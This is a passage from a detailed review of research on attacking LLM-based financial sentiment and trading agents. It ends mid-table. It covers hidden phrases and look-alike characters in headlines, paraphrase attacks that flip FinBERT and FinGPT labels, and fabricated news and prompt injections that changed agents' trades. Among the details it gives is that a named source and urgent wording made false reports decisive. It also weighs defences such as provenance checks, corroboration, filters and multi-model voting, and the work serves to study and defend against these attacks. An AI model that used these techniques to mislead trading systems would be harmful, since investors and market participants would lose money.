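OpenAI's o3 resisted both attacks best. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning, which let it detect and correct the Cyrillic letters. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 Pro, a version of the same model that reasons for longer, did far worse on both tests.

A confidence filter wouldn't have caught the hidden text, because the text raised the models' average stated confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the increase was 0.31 for o3 and 0.45 for 4o-mini-high.

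Some of the other figures are hard to believe. The hidden phrase reportedly reversed 45% of GPT-4o's labels but lowered its average label by only 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. For both to be true, a phrase of bad news must have improved the labels of many other headlines. In the trading results, the share of days on which the look-alike attack affected the system equals the fall in matching accuracy, to one decimal place, for nine of the ten models. Because the first figure is based on days and the second on headlines, nine matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The average changes in return for these nine models, from 0.5 points for o3 to 4.0 for FinGPT, therefore deserve little weight.

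Rizvani and colleagues also conclude that the most profitable models were the most vulnerable, but the ranking by profit could easily be luck. Without altered text, the best and worst models' returns differ by 4.3 points, and a single day of altered text moved the FinBERT version's return up or down by an average of 4.46 points.

### Who could alter a headline

In the study, the attacker has no access to the trading system and must change the headline before it arrives. A dishonest writer or editor could do this, or someone who intercepts the news on its way from the publisher. Rizvani and colleagues consider an attack inside a news vendor very unlikely.

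In September 2025, the researchers also invited 83 finance professionals to answer a questionnaire, and 27 did. Of these, 12 worked in asset management and 8 at hedge funds. Nineteen said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Twenty-four thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated or malicious news could mislead an AI system into an incorrect trade. That question covered every kind of manipulated news, so someone thinking of an ordinary false report would also have said yes. Sixteen said that data vendors prepare the news, and the researchers consider vendors the hardest part of the chain to attack.

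People who collect news from websites themselves are more exposed. Rizvani and colleagues found that all three platforms they examined for building or testing trading systems (Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB) pass text along with little or no cleaning, and they notified the maintainers. Even on these platforms, the hidden phrase stays hidden only if the headline keeps its web formatting until it reaches the model. In a plain-text feed, a person reading the headline would see the phrase and the formatting code around it.

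Owners would struggle to notice an attack from their results, because the system made money even in the worst trial and they can't see how much it would have made without the attack.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Cleaning the input doesn't protect against rewording, which needs no strange characters or hidden text. In *Sentiment Spin* (2023), Leippold used GPT-3 to reword sentences from Financial PhraseBank. The reworded versions fooled word-list methods for close to 99% of negative sentences, but models such as BERT, on which FinBERT is based, held up well.

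That reassurance didn't last long. A year later, Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used the newer GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT. GPT-4o wrote paraphrases of each sentence, and the researchers picked those that GPT-4o treated as nearly identical to the original but the target model represented very differently. In a review of the 2026 journal version, tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reports the following results for PhraseBank:

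| Model | Accuracy, original sentences | Accuracy, reworded sentences | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.2% | 71.0% | 30% |
| FinGPT | 99.2% | 78.5% | 22% |

The original accuracy is so high because both models had trained on these sentences. But memorised wording doesn't explain the whole effect. On two datasets the models hadn't trained on, rewording changed 54% of FinBERT's labels for tweets and 50% for headlines, and slightly over 40% of FinGPT's.

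The attack probably needs access to the target model's internals, since the selection depends on how the target represents each sentence. Leippold and Turetken state this requirement in their own abstract, but the review describes the attack as needing no such access. The requirement hardly protects users of FinBERT and FinGPT, which anyone can download, but it would make the same attack harder on a private model.

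Three kinds of wording caused most of the errors. Both models relied on words such as "rose" and "down", and often missed a change when a sentence gave only the old and new figures. FinBERT treated "fell" as bad news even when a loss fell, a weakness Vamvourellis and Mehta also found. A single word could also outweigh its context, as when FinBERT gave a negative label to a statement that sales were expected "to fall between" two amounts.

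GPT-4o also checked whether each paraphrase kept the original sentiment, but like human annotators, it has trouble telling positive from neutral. Most of FinGPT's changed labels went from positive to neutral, so some may be reasonable. Changes from positive to negative are clearer mistakes. According to tommijohnsen, they made up over 20% for FinBERT on PhraseBank but less than 11% for FinGPT on all three datasets.

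A trading system that reads good news as neutral misses a purchase, while one that reads it as bad may bet against the share. tommijohnsen therefore considers FinGPT's errors less harmful than the overall rates suggest. That is right for good news, but a system that already owns the share can lose money if it reads a warning as neutral.

These results measure changes in labels, but an older experiment with different models measured financial losses. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) describes an attacker who can't edit anyone's tweet but can quote it with one word replaced. This increased a simulated portfolio's losses by 32%. Averaging across headlines would often dilute the effect of a single reworded one, but it protects small companies less because their own press release may be the only news about them that week.

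### Companies that write for machine readers

A company's own staff are best placed to choose its wording. They don't need to break into a news feed, and choosing words is generally lawful as long as the statement is accurate and doesn't mislead investors. They can also run a draft through FinBERT before publishing it.

Companies were adapting their filings to software before language models came into use. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, the economists Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang used download records for American company filings to estimate what share of each company's readers were programs. Companies that expected more of these readers made their filings easier for software to process. After two researchers published a list of negative financial words in 2011, these companies also began to avoid words that programs would count as negative, more than words that only people would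 find negative.

Language models have since taken over some of this reading. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B to classify passages of corporate disclosure because there were too many to sort by hand. Leippold wrote in 2023 that companies were adapting their language to AI readers. But the paraphrase experiments show only that such wording could work on FinBERT and FinGPT, not that companies use it. A study like the one by Cao and colleagues could check whether companies with many machine readers have begun to drop phrases that FinBERT misclassifies but word lists score correctly. If they have, they are probably writing for the newer models.

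Companies can word a report to help a machine read it correctly or to mislead it. A company that changes "our net loss fell" to "our net loss narrowed" helps FinBERT read the sentence correctly. If a company gives last year's profit and then this year's lower one without saying that profits fell, a model may label the bad news neutral. Both statements are true, so a system that checks only facts and sources would accept them.

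### Testing a label with paraphrases

An operator can use the same technique as a defence. Another model rewords each headline several times, the trading system's model labels every version, and the system abstains if the labels differ. Neither the review nor the abstract reports a test of this in a trading system, and its false-positive rate could be high. If a harmless paraphrase changes the label 5% of the time, a system that uses five paraphrases and abstains whenever any label changes will block about 23% of genuine headlines. If it abstains only when at least three of the five change, it will block about 0.1%, but it may miss some headlines worded to mislead it. These figures assume that the label changes are independent. In practice they would tend to cluster on the same headlines, because some sentences are more sensitive to rewording than others.

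The review lists other defences that Leippold and Turetken propose, including training the model on the paraphrases that fooled it. Tests on borrowers' descriptions in online lending suggest that such training can make a model more robust without making its predictions worse, though a model trained on one attacker's paraphrases may still fail on another's. Operators could also combine models with different designs, or rewrite every sentence in a standard form before labelling it.

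Rewriting financial text into a standard form is difficult because financial language has no agreed one, as tommijohnsen points out, and because the rewriting can change the label. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) used models from the GPT and Qwen families to rewrite sentences so that a grammar program could process them. Depending on the model and the prompt, only 38% to 72% of the rewritten sentences kept enough of the meaning, kept FinBERT's label and could be processed. Neutral sentences kept their label less often than positive or negative ones. A system that rewrites news this way could therefore mislabel routine announcements and trade on them, even without an attacker.

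tommijohnsen also suggests replacing small models such as FinBERT with the largest general ones, which have become cheap enough to read every headline. They probably do cope better with rewording, since the OpenAI models that Vamvourellis and Mehta tested understood "smaller loss" correctly. But Leippold and Turetken's experiment can't confirm it for GPT-4o, because their method kept only the paraphrases that GPT-4o itself considered equivalent. An operator who wants to know would have to let a different model write and select the paraphrases, and have people check that the meaning stayed the same.

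## False news written to trigger an action

A system can read a false report correctly, follow its owner's rules and still make a bad trade, because the reported event never happened. The Associated Press tweet of 2013 illustrated this.

In a prompt injection, the attacker instructs the model to do something its owner never wanted, so the operator can try to make the model ignore instructions that arrive in the news. This defence doesn't work against fabricated news, because the system exists to act on news. A fabricated-news attack also requires little access. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post in public places that feed the agent's news, and who doesn't know the agent's instructions or which model it uses.

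### How often false reports changed a decision

Wang and Saxena tested their GPT-4o-mini trading agent on about 10,000 decisions involving 15 American stocks. In the main comparison, they tried each of 25 fabricated news items and 20 instruction-style texts ten times on every stock. The fabricated items changed 61.7% of decisions, while the instruction-style texts changed 13.8%.

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
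|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| False panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Claim that several sources agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| Instruction that claims authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Instruction that replaces the agent's task | 16.9% |
| Instruction to bypass trading rules | 8.9% |
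| Instruction to misuse tools | 6.7% |

Some of these categories are debatable. The agent has no tools, so an instruction to misuse them can't work as intended, and leaving out that row raises the average for instructions to 16.2%. The one-sided selections also include an instruction to decide on that evidence alone, which makes them partly prompt injections. Leaving them out raises the average for fabricated items to about 64%, and the gap between the two averages remains large either way.

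The low figure for instructions comes from fixed texts that nobody had adapted to the model, so it doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor problem. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by the same two researchers, cites tests on general-purpose agents in which ordinary hidden instructions succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

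Some of the 62% may come from adding any text at all. When Wang and Saxena repeated decisions without an attack, none changed, but they didn't test the effect of adding a neutral item. Lu and Zhang (2026) did make this kind of comparison in *The Corroboration Illusion*, using small open models that read news and forecast events. Of the best-performing forecaster's predictions that started below 50%, 77% rose above it when five false articles arguing for "yes" were added, compared with 23% when five balanced articles on the same topic were added. If trading agents respond similarly, the effect of the false content itself is smaller than 62%, though still large.

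In another test, Wang and Saxena invented reports of 22 kinds of event, such as takeovers and profit warnings. The reports changed 543 of 990 trading decisions (55%), and 87% of the changes went in the direction the report implied. Most of the other changes cancelled a planned purchase after bad news.

False news can change an agent's decision without losing the owner money. Wang and Saxena also ran a two-month backtest on six stocks, with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowing in each account. A single false report made little difference to the final value. Repeated false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, mainly because of a $4,904 gain on the chip maker Micron, while repeated false bad news cost $309. But each false piece of good news made the agent commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. This exposed the owner to a large bet that was unrelated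 to the strategy and made money because the market happened to rise.

### Credibility cues, planned actions and company names

The presentation of a claim can matter as much as its content. Wang and Saxena started with a false report that changed every decision. Removing either its named source or its urgent wording cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, even though the claim stayed the same. Adding a warning that the news was unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, and length made little difference.

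That drop to zero comes from five runs per version of one report about one stock, so it shows only that such cues can be decisive. Other agents act without them. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, an unsourced report of an investigation by the SEC, the American securities regulator, made DeepSeek and Gemini models sell every time. Lu and Zhang found that the publisher made almost no difference to their forecasters. The same false articles shifted the average probability by 0.215 when labelled as coming from major news agencies and by 0.212 when labelled as coming from obscure websites.

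Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent gives weight to a source that a forecaster ignores. But they removed the source from the sentence, whereas Lu and Zhang changed a separate label. The two studies also used different models. Testing each change on the same agent would show which difference matters.

The success rate also depends heavily on what the agent had planned to do, partly because the researchers count an attack as successful only if it changes the agent's decision. The false indicator panel, which suggested that the price would rise, changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to do nothing, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. An agent that already planned to buy has no reason to change its decision after false good news, so the attack counts as a failure even if the agent believed the panel. False reports of specific events changed 69% of planned holds and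 all of the planned purchases.

The same problem hides the effect on agents that already own shares. In Wang and Saxena's test, false reports changed none of the decisions because the agent would have sold its shares anyway, so the test can't show how an agent that meant to keep its shares would react. The agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* started with 300 shares and mostly kept them in a quiet market. When they sold on the false SEC report, they sold all or nearly all their shares. A similar rumour changed only 29% of decisions by the GPT-4o-mini agent, which usually had no shares to sell.

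Instructions about risk also affect how often false reports change an agent's decisions. On five stocks, false reports changed 70% of decisions when the agent was told to be aggressive and 28% when it was told to be conservative. Under the conservative setting, no decisions changed for the three stocks the agent planned to leave alone, but 70% still changed for the two it planned to buy. A cautious setting therefore still leaves the owner exposed whenever the agent is about to trade.

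The agent was better at checking which company a report concerned. Reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions. The main exception was Nvidia, where false news about Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed 32% of decisions. Those changes may be reasonable, since bad news for a large technology company can affect its suppliers.

Success also varied from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, but this difference reflects the agent's plans on one date more than the companies themselves. The agent planned to do nothing with Amazon on that date but planned to buy it in a later test.

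### Larger and newer models

To see whether a better model would help, Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on five stocks, three times each.

| Model | Specific event | Market mood | Indicator panel | Several sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

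GPT-4o ignored the false indicator panel and the claim that several sources agreed, probably because both conflicted with the real market data in its input. It nearly always acted on a false report of an arrest or a resignation, which it had nothing to compare against.

GPT-5 acted on false events less than half as often as GPT-4o but accepted the false indicator panel far more often. These differences largely cancel out, so the averages are similar, and Wang and Saxena conclude from this that GPT-5's reasoning is no defence. But the averages count false events twice, because two of the five attacks were of that type. If each type counted once, the rates would be about 32% for GPT-4o and 46% for GPT-5, so which model does better depends on which attacks one expects.

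Some of GPT-5's changed decisions may also be due to ordinary inconsistency. Its temperature can't be set to zero, so the researchers treated the majority decision from three runs without the attack as normal. Their check for random changes covered only the GPT-4o-mini agent.

In these tests and the main comparison, a marker in the input flagged the false item as adversarial. An attacker is unlikely to include one, so the researchers also placed 12 false reports at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines.

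| Model | Changed decisions, item flagged | Changed decisions, item mixed into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude seemed immune to the false reports when they were flagged, but not when the flag was removed. The item's position in the feed also changed, so the flag may not explain the whole difference. These rates can't be generalised to false news as a whole, because the researchers chose the 12 reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini and tested only Apple, Tesla and Nvidia. Even on GPT-4o-mini, the flagged versions changed only 34% of decisions, compared with 55% for all 22 kinds of event on 15 stocks, so the choice of stocks and dates evidently matters a great deal.

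Results on models released since then are mixed. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. Two of these were the Associated Press tweet, with one name changed, and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99% of decisions after each of these two, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold nearly as often. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the same two hoaxes, and 307 of its replies said the news needed confirmation.

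Luna still sold in 77% of decisions after the unsourced SEC report, so it wasn't consistently sceptical. When a model holds its shares until news is confirmed, an unattended system also needs a way to look for that confirmation. Otherwise the model may keep the shares through a genuine disaster.

Neither study includes the strongest commercial models of autumn 2026, and the same two researchers wrote both. Independent tests on more stocks would be more informative than another set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

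### Why other success rates aren't comparable

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate of 26.67%. The software makes small changes to genuine news, such as altering a figure or a cause, and rejects versions that stray too far from the original or that a detector flags as false. It learns which changes affected the agent's earlier decisions and uses those more often. The test covered 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023, so the success rate corresponds to 16 days on which the agent's decision changed.

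Liu and colleagues' software also rewrites part of the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish news couldn't do. Without this rewriting, the attack changed the agent's decisions on 14 days instead of 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent also carries its memory from day to day, so one changed decision can lead to others without any new deception. Wang and Saxena instead compare each decision with an unattacked decision from the same starting position.

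In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured returns instead of changed decisions. They gave each agent $5,000 to trade for a month in about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. In each test they interfered with one part of the system. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news, so in this test false news left it worse off than no news.

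A second agent, which followed fixed steps, earned 5.83% with false news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but they report returns of 0.91% and 0.99% for that agent without an attack. They don't report how it performed with genuine news, so we can't tell from the 5.83% whether false news helped or hurt it.

The most damaging of the tested attacks changed the system's internal records. The software kept reporting that the fixed-step agent owned shares it had already sold, so the agent kept selling, built up a large bet against a rising market and lost 61%. The same kind of attack made the other agent buy one share repeatedly because its records always showed that it owned none. The price rose, so this agent earned 9.83%, more than it did without the attack. A corrupted system can therefore look successful if it is judged only by its return.

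Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, altered prices instead of news. They had 12 models trade cryptocurrency on genuine price histories and on versions with added noise or misleading signals. Seven models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 on every version. Yuan and colleagues think these models probably made few trades or simply bought and held, so their stable scores may mean that they ignored the information rather than resisted manipulation.

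A steady score doesn't always mean that a model was inactive. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 appeared to trade actively, and their scores still stayed within 2.5 points. Gemma 3 27B had the best score on genuine prices, but its score fell from 62.7 to 34.2 when the researchers added noise.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the researchers measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Posts in the agent's news | Changed decisions from the same starting position | 62% |
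| Liu and colleagues | Genuine news and part of the prompt | Changed decisions over 60 linked days | 26.67% |
| Yan and colleagues | News, tools, prompts or records | Return over a month | Fell from 11.59% to 5.26% with false news |
| Yuan and colleagues | Past prices | Combined score for return and risk | Hardly changed for 7 of 12 models |
| Lu and Zhang | Articles in a news archive | Forecasts moved across 50% | 56% with one false article |

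The two studies use different agents, assets, attackers and comparisons, so the difference between 62% and 26.67% doesn't show that inventing news works more than twice as well as editing it. A fair test would apply both attacks to the same agent on the same days, and add a neutral item as a placebo.

### What a filter can learn from the text

The obvious defence is to filter out false items, but many existing filters detect instructions to the model, which a fabricated report doesn't contain.

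False news is harder to detect, because a filter that reads only the post can distinguish false reports from true ones only to the extent that their wording differs. If two posts on different days use the same words to report an executive's arrest, and only one of the arrests happened, the filter must give both the same answer. If it blocks 90% of false reports written in a certain way, it will also block 90% of true reports written that way.

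Wang and Saxena's test of credibility cues supports this argument. A named source and urgent wording made a false report effective. Genuine breaking news also has these features, so a filter that removed them would also stop the agent from acting on real events. Wang and Saxena didn't run such a filter on genuine news, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

False articles can also differ from genuine ones in ways unrelated to their truth. Lu and Zhang filtered articles by how predictable their text was, because language models tend to write more predictable text than journalists. At a setting that blocked 5% of genuine articles, the filter blocked every false one. When Lu and Zhang made the false articles less predictable, the filter caught only 31% of them, and those that got through still moved 67% of forecasts. The filter would also miss a false article written by a person, and might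 block a true one that a newspaper had drafted with a language model.

Filtering for relevance can help the attacker. Lu and Zhang's forecasters rated every article's relevance from 1 to 6 before using it. False articles averaged 5.8 because attackers had written them for the specific question, while genuine articles averaged 3.4. A forecaster with a stricter filter was more accurate on ordinary news, but during an attack 74% of the articles it kept were false, compared with 41% for the more lenient version.

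### Checking where a report came from

*Provenance*, the record of where an item came from and how it reached the system, gives a filter information that isn't in the text. Lu and Zhang tested a simple version that accepted only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive. False articles from unknown publishers then had no measurable effect, and forecasts on ordinary news stayed about as accurate. But when the false articles carried the names of approved publishers, 77% of forecasts moved again, because the archive recorded whatever publisher name came with an article without anyone checking it.

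A digital signature would make the name much harder to forge, but it proves only who published a report. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* looks at four hoaxes and finds that a check of the source's label would probably have accepted all of them. One was a press release in 2000, carried by a commercial newswire, that falsely reported bad news about the technology company Emulex and wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. Another was the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account. The other two, the Pentagon report and a false 2022 tweet about the drug maker Lilly, came from fake verified accounts.

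Requiring a signature from the company could have exposed the Emulex release as fake. It wouldn't have helped with the Associated Press tweet, because that news didn't concern a company and the hackers controlled the genuine account. Checking whether other outlets were reporting the same news would have been a better test of the tweet.

Wang and Saxena propose acting only on claims that the company concerned has signed or filed officially, though the infrastructure for this doesn't exist yet. Such a rule would also miss or delay a lot of genuine news, including some of the bad news that shareholders most need. Companies announce their own results and takeovers, but have little reason to confirm a journalist's report of fraud.

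### Waiting for another source

Corroborating a story requires independent sources but not the company's cooperation. A program that counted outlets would have found the old United Airlines bankruptcy story in several places, even though every version came from one article.

The software must also count the sources itself, because a post that claimed several sources agreed changed 61.6% of the GPT-4o-mini agent's decisions. Lu and Zhang tried a more careful method, in which the model makes a separate forecast from each article and the system uses the median. With one false article, 18% of forecasts moved, not much more than the 12% that moved without an attack. With five false articles, 52% moved, because the false articles were then the majority.

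*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulates a market in which agents ignore a headline unless a second source confirms it. The simulation gave the false headline no second source, so it could not affect their trades. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs.

No test has yet measured how agents respond when genuine outlets contradict a false report. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines to the feed, and their false report still changed every decision in a test on three stocks. But the added headlines covered the wider market, and none denied the claim. In practice, a company may deny a false report within minutes, and an agent that reads the denial might reverse its decision or never make it.

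Waiting for confirmation reduces the gain from true reports, even when the check works. Suppose that a system receives 100 urgent reports. If it acts at once, it gains 1% on each true report and loses 10% on each false one. If it waits, it finds a second source for 90% of the true reports and none of the false ones, but by then the price has moved and each trade gains only 0.4%. These invented figures give the following totals, before trading costs.

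| False reports among the 100 | Act at once | Wait for a second source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +78% of one stake | +35% |
| 6 | +34% | +34% |
| 10 | −10% | +32% |

Waiting gives a better return than acting at once only if more than about six in every hundred urgent reports are false. But if copied stories lead the system to accept about half of the ten false reports in the last row, waiting loses about 18% of a stake, compared with 10% for acting at once, because the system gives up most of its gains and still suffers half of the large losses.

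A system that tries to act within seconds may lose too much by waiting for a second source. A system that already waits overnight, like the one Rizvani and colleagues built, can look for a second source and lose almost nothing. Fast systems could trade a smaller amount until another source appears. Wang and Saxena propose limiting each position according to how well the system can verify the claim, but they haven't tested this.

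### Counting the true news that a safeguard blocks

A safeguard that blocks all news would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the system useless. The inactive models in TraderBench produced much the same result unintentionally. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless researchers also report the false-positive rate.

Suppose a feed contains 10 false items and 9,990 genuine ones. Filter A stops nine of the false items and blocks 10% of the genuine ones. Filter B stops six and blocks 1%. Filter A has the lower attack success rate, but it blocks about 900 more genuine items. If filter B were strict enough to block 10% of the genuine items too, it might stop all ten false ones, which would make it the better filter.

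Wang and Saxena therefore recommend comparing safeguards at the same false-positive rate and plotting how attack success changes as each safeguard becomes stricter. An operator can then decide how much genuine news it is willing to lose and choose the safeguard that stops the most attacks at that level.

The kind of genuine news in the test also matters. If 2% of genuine items are urgent reports of major events, a filter could block all of them and still have a false-positive rate of only 2%. The system would then miss all the news most likely to move prices. A useful test would measure the rate separately for genuine breaking news, including reports that only one outlet carried at first.

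None of the studies here does this for a trading agent. Wang and Saxena's most effective defence cut the attack success rate to about 9%. It is a pipeline in which one model combines several others' assessments before the agent trades. They put its false-positive rate at roughly zero because it made the same decisions as the single agent on ordinary news for eight stocks. With only eight cases, the true rate could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. Only one of the eight decisions was a trade, so the test is little evidence of whether the pipeline would still act on genuine urgent news.

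## Using several models, and what happens when they share a mistake

The most effective defence that Wang and Saxena tested divides the decision among several agents. In a simpler version, an operator asks three models about each headline and follows the majority. This helps less when the models make mistakes on the same headlines.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three models label each headline good or bad, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.8³, or 51.2%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, so the vote removes almost half the errors.

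Now suppose that in half of all cases the models are either all right or all wrong, because the same wording helps or misleads all of them. In those cases the majority of three models is no more accurate than a single model. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6%, or 84.8%, of all cases. Adding models can't raise this above 90%, because accuracy in the shared half stays at 80%.

| | Independent mistakes | Models stand or fall together in half of cases |
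|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 98.5% | 86.3% |

The last row matters to an operator who acts only when the models are unanimous. If the operator assumes that the models' mistakes are independent, a unanimous label seems almost certain to be right. In the second column, a unanimous label is wrong about one time in seven, so the system may bet too much on it.

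Voting also increases errors when each model is more likely to be wrong than right. Wang and Saxena found that a false report changed GPT-4o-mini's decision roughly 62% of the time. If a false report had a 62% chance of changing each of three models' decisions, and the chances were independent, it would change the majority's decision 68% of the time.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested three models with hoaxes, and a majority vote would have helped against one hoax but not another. Only Gemini usually sold after the false tweet about Lilly, so a majority would have sold only about 24% of the time. But all three models sold every time after the false press release, and voting doesn't protect against a text that misleads every model. The same applies when several models vote on how to settle a contract.

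### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. It counts how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

On Helm, a set of test results published by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above random is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But shared mistakes make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

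Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer only 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face, if they came from the same company. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. The Helm coefficients imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer to about 74% of the questions both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

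Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models picked the same answer, and the paper traces some of the agreement to flaws in the test. As models improve, faulty questions account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong, so accurate models could look more alike than they are. Disputed labels in Financial PhraseBank could have the same effect.

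Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went against it.

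That comparison puts voting at a disadvantage, because the weak models vote too and nobody knows in advance which model will perform best. A vote among the best three might have done better. Still, the comparison shows that an operator can lose accuracy by adding weaker models to a strong one.

Results on legal and general-knowledge questions don't show how often models misread the same financial headline. The six models that Cheng and colleagues compared often disagreed about headlines, which suggests that their mistakes overlap only partly. An operator can measure the overlap directly by running the candidate models on headlines that people have labelled. In the two-label example, at least two of the three models would be wrong on 10.4% of headlines if their mistakes were independent. A rate nearer 15% would mean that the models act as a single model on about half of the headlines and err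 independently on the rest.

Shared mistakes also make it less reliable to have a second model check the first one's answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. Each marker therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A model that approves trades could likewise pass errors that it would also have made.

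### Four ways to divide a trading decision

Agents in a trading pipeline usually do different jobs instead of voting on the same question. Wang and Saxena compared their single agent with three such pipelines:

- In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, which passes an assessment to the trader.
- In the aggregator design, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, its price pattern and the mood around it. An aggregator combines their reports for the trader.
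- In the debate, three analysts write separate assessments and exchange views over two rounds. The trader then reads the whole record.

Every design received the same market data, news and trading instructions. Wang and Saxena planted one text of each type on eight stocks and ran each combination five times, which gave 200 attacked runs per pipeline.

| Planted text | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
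|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague claim about the market's mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| False panel of technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Claim that several sources agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

These figures count changes from the single agent's ordinary decision. A pipeline that rarely trades could look safe by this measure, so Wang and Saxena also compared each pipeline with its own ordinary decisions. The chain's rate rose to 31%, the aggregator's to 9.5% and the debate's to 83.5%.

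They attribute the difference to what reaches the trader. In the first two pipelines, a reviewer or aggregator compares the planted claim with the market data and any other assessments, and the trader receives a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeat the claim to one another until it looks like a consensus, and the trader acts because three analysts agree.

The explanation is plausible, but the first row of the table suggests it is incomplete. The chain has no separate analysts to compare, yet it stopped false reports of specific events exactly as well as the aggregator did. The separate analysts seem to help mainly against the other types of text, which often conflict with real market data. They all read the same news feed, so none of them can check whether an executive has been arrested.

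Rewriting may explain the success against false events, because a summary may drop the named source and urgent wording that made one of Wang and Saxena's false reports effective. Without them, a trader has less reason to act. The researchers could test this by having the aggregator copy the source and urgent wording into its summary.

If rewriting is the reason, the pipeline will also tone down true breaking news. Wang and Saxena measured the aggregator's near-zero false-positive rate on eight ordinary decisions and didn't test it on true reports of sudden events, so the 9% could mean either that the pipeline detects false news or that it reacts weakly to all urgent news.

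The planted claim still appeared in some agent's output in every attacked run of all three pipelines. Wang and Saxena searched for the claim's key words, so an analyst that mentioned the claim only to doubt it would also count. An operator therefore can't tell from such a search whether the pipeline is about to trade on the claim.

### When one false report decides the vote

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a real majority vote. Their system had three analysts, one each for prices, social media posts and news. It traded Bitcoin and the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla over the first quarter of 2026, after its models' training cutoffs. In each of the two attacks below, the researchers tampered with a tenth of the items that one analyst read. One attack replaced news articles with false ones, and the other added instructions to social media posts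 (a prompt injection).

Their definition of attack success rate is stricter than Wang and Saxena's. It excludes days when the system would have made the attacker's chosen trade anyway, and on the remaining days it counts only decisions that switched to that trade. The rates below are with GPT-4.1 making the main decisions.

| Attack and intended trade | Majority vote | Analysts revise after reading one another | Chain | One agent decides from all reports |
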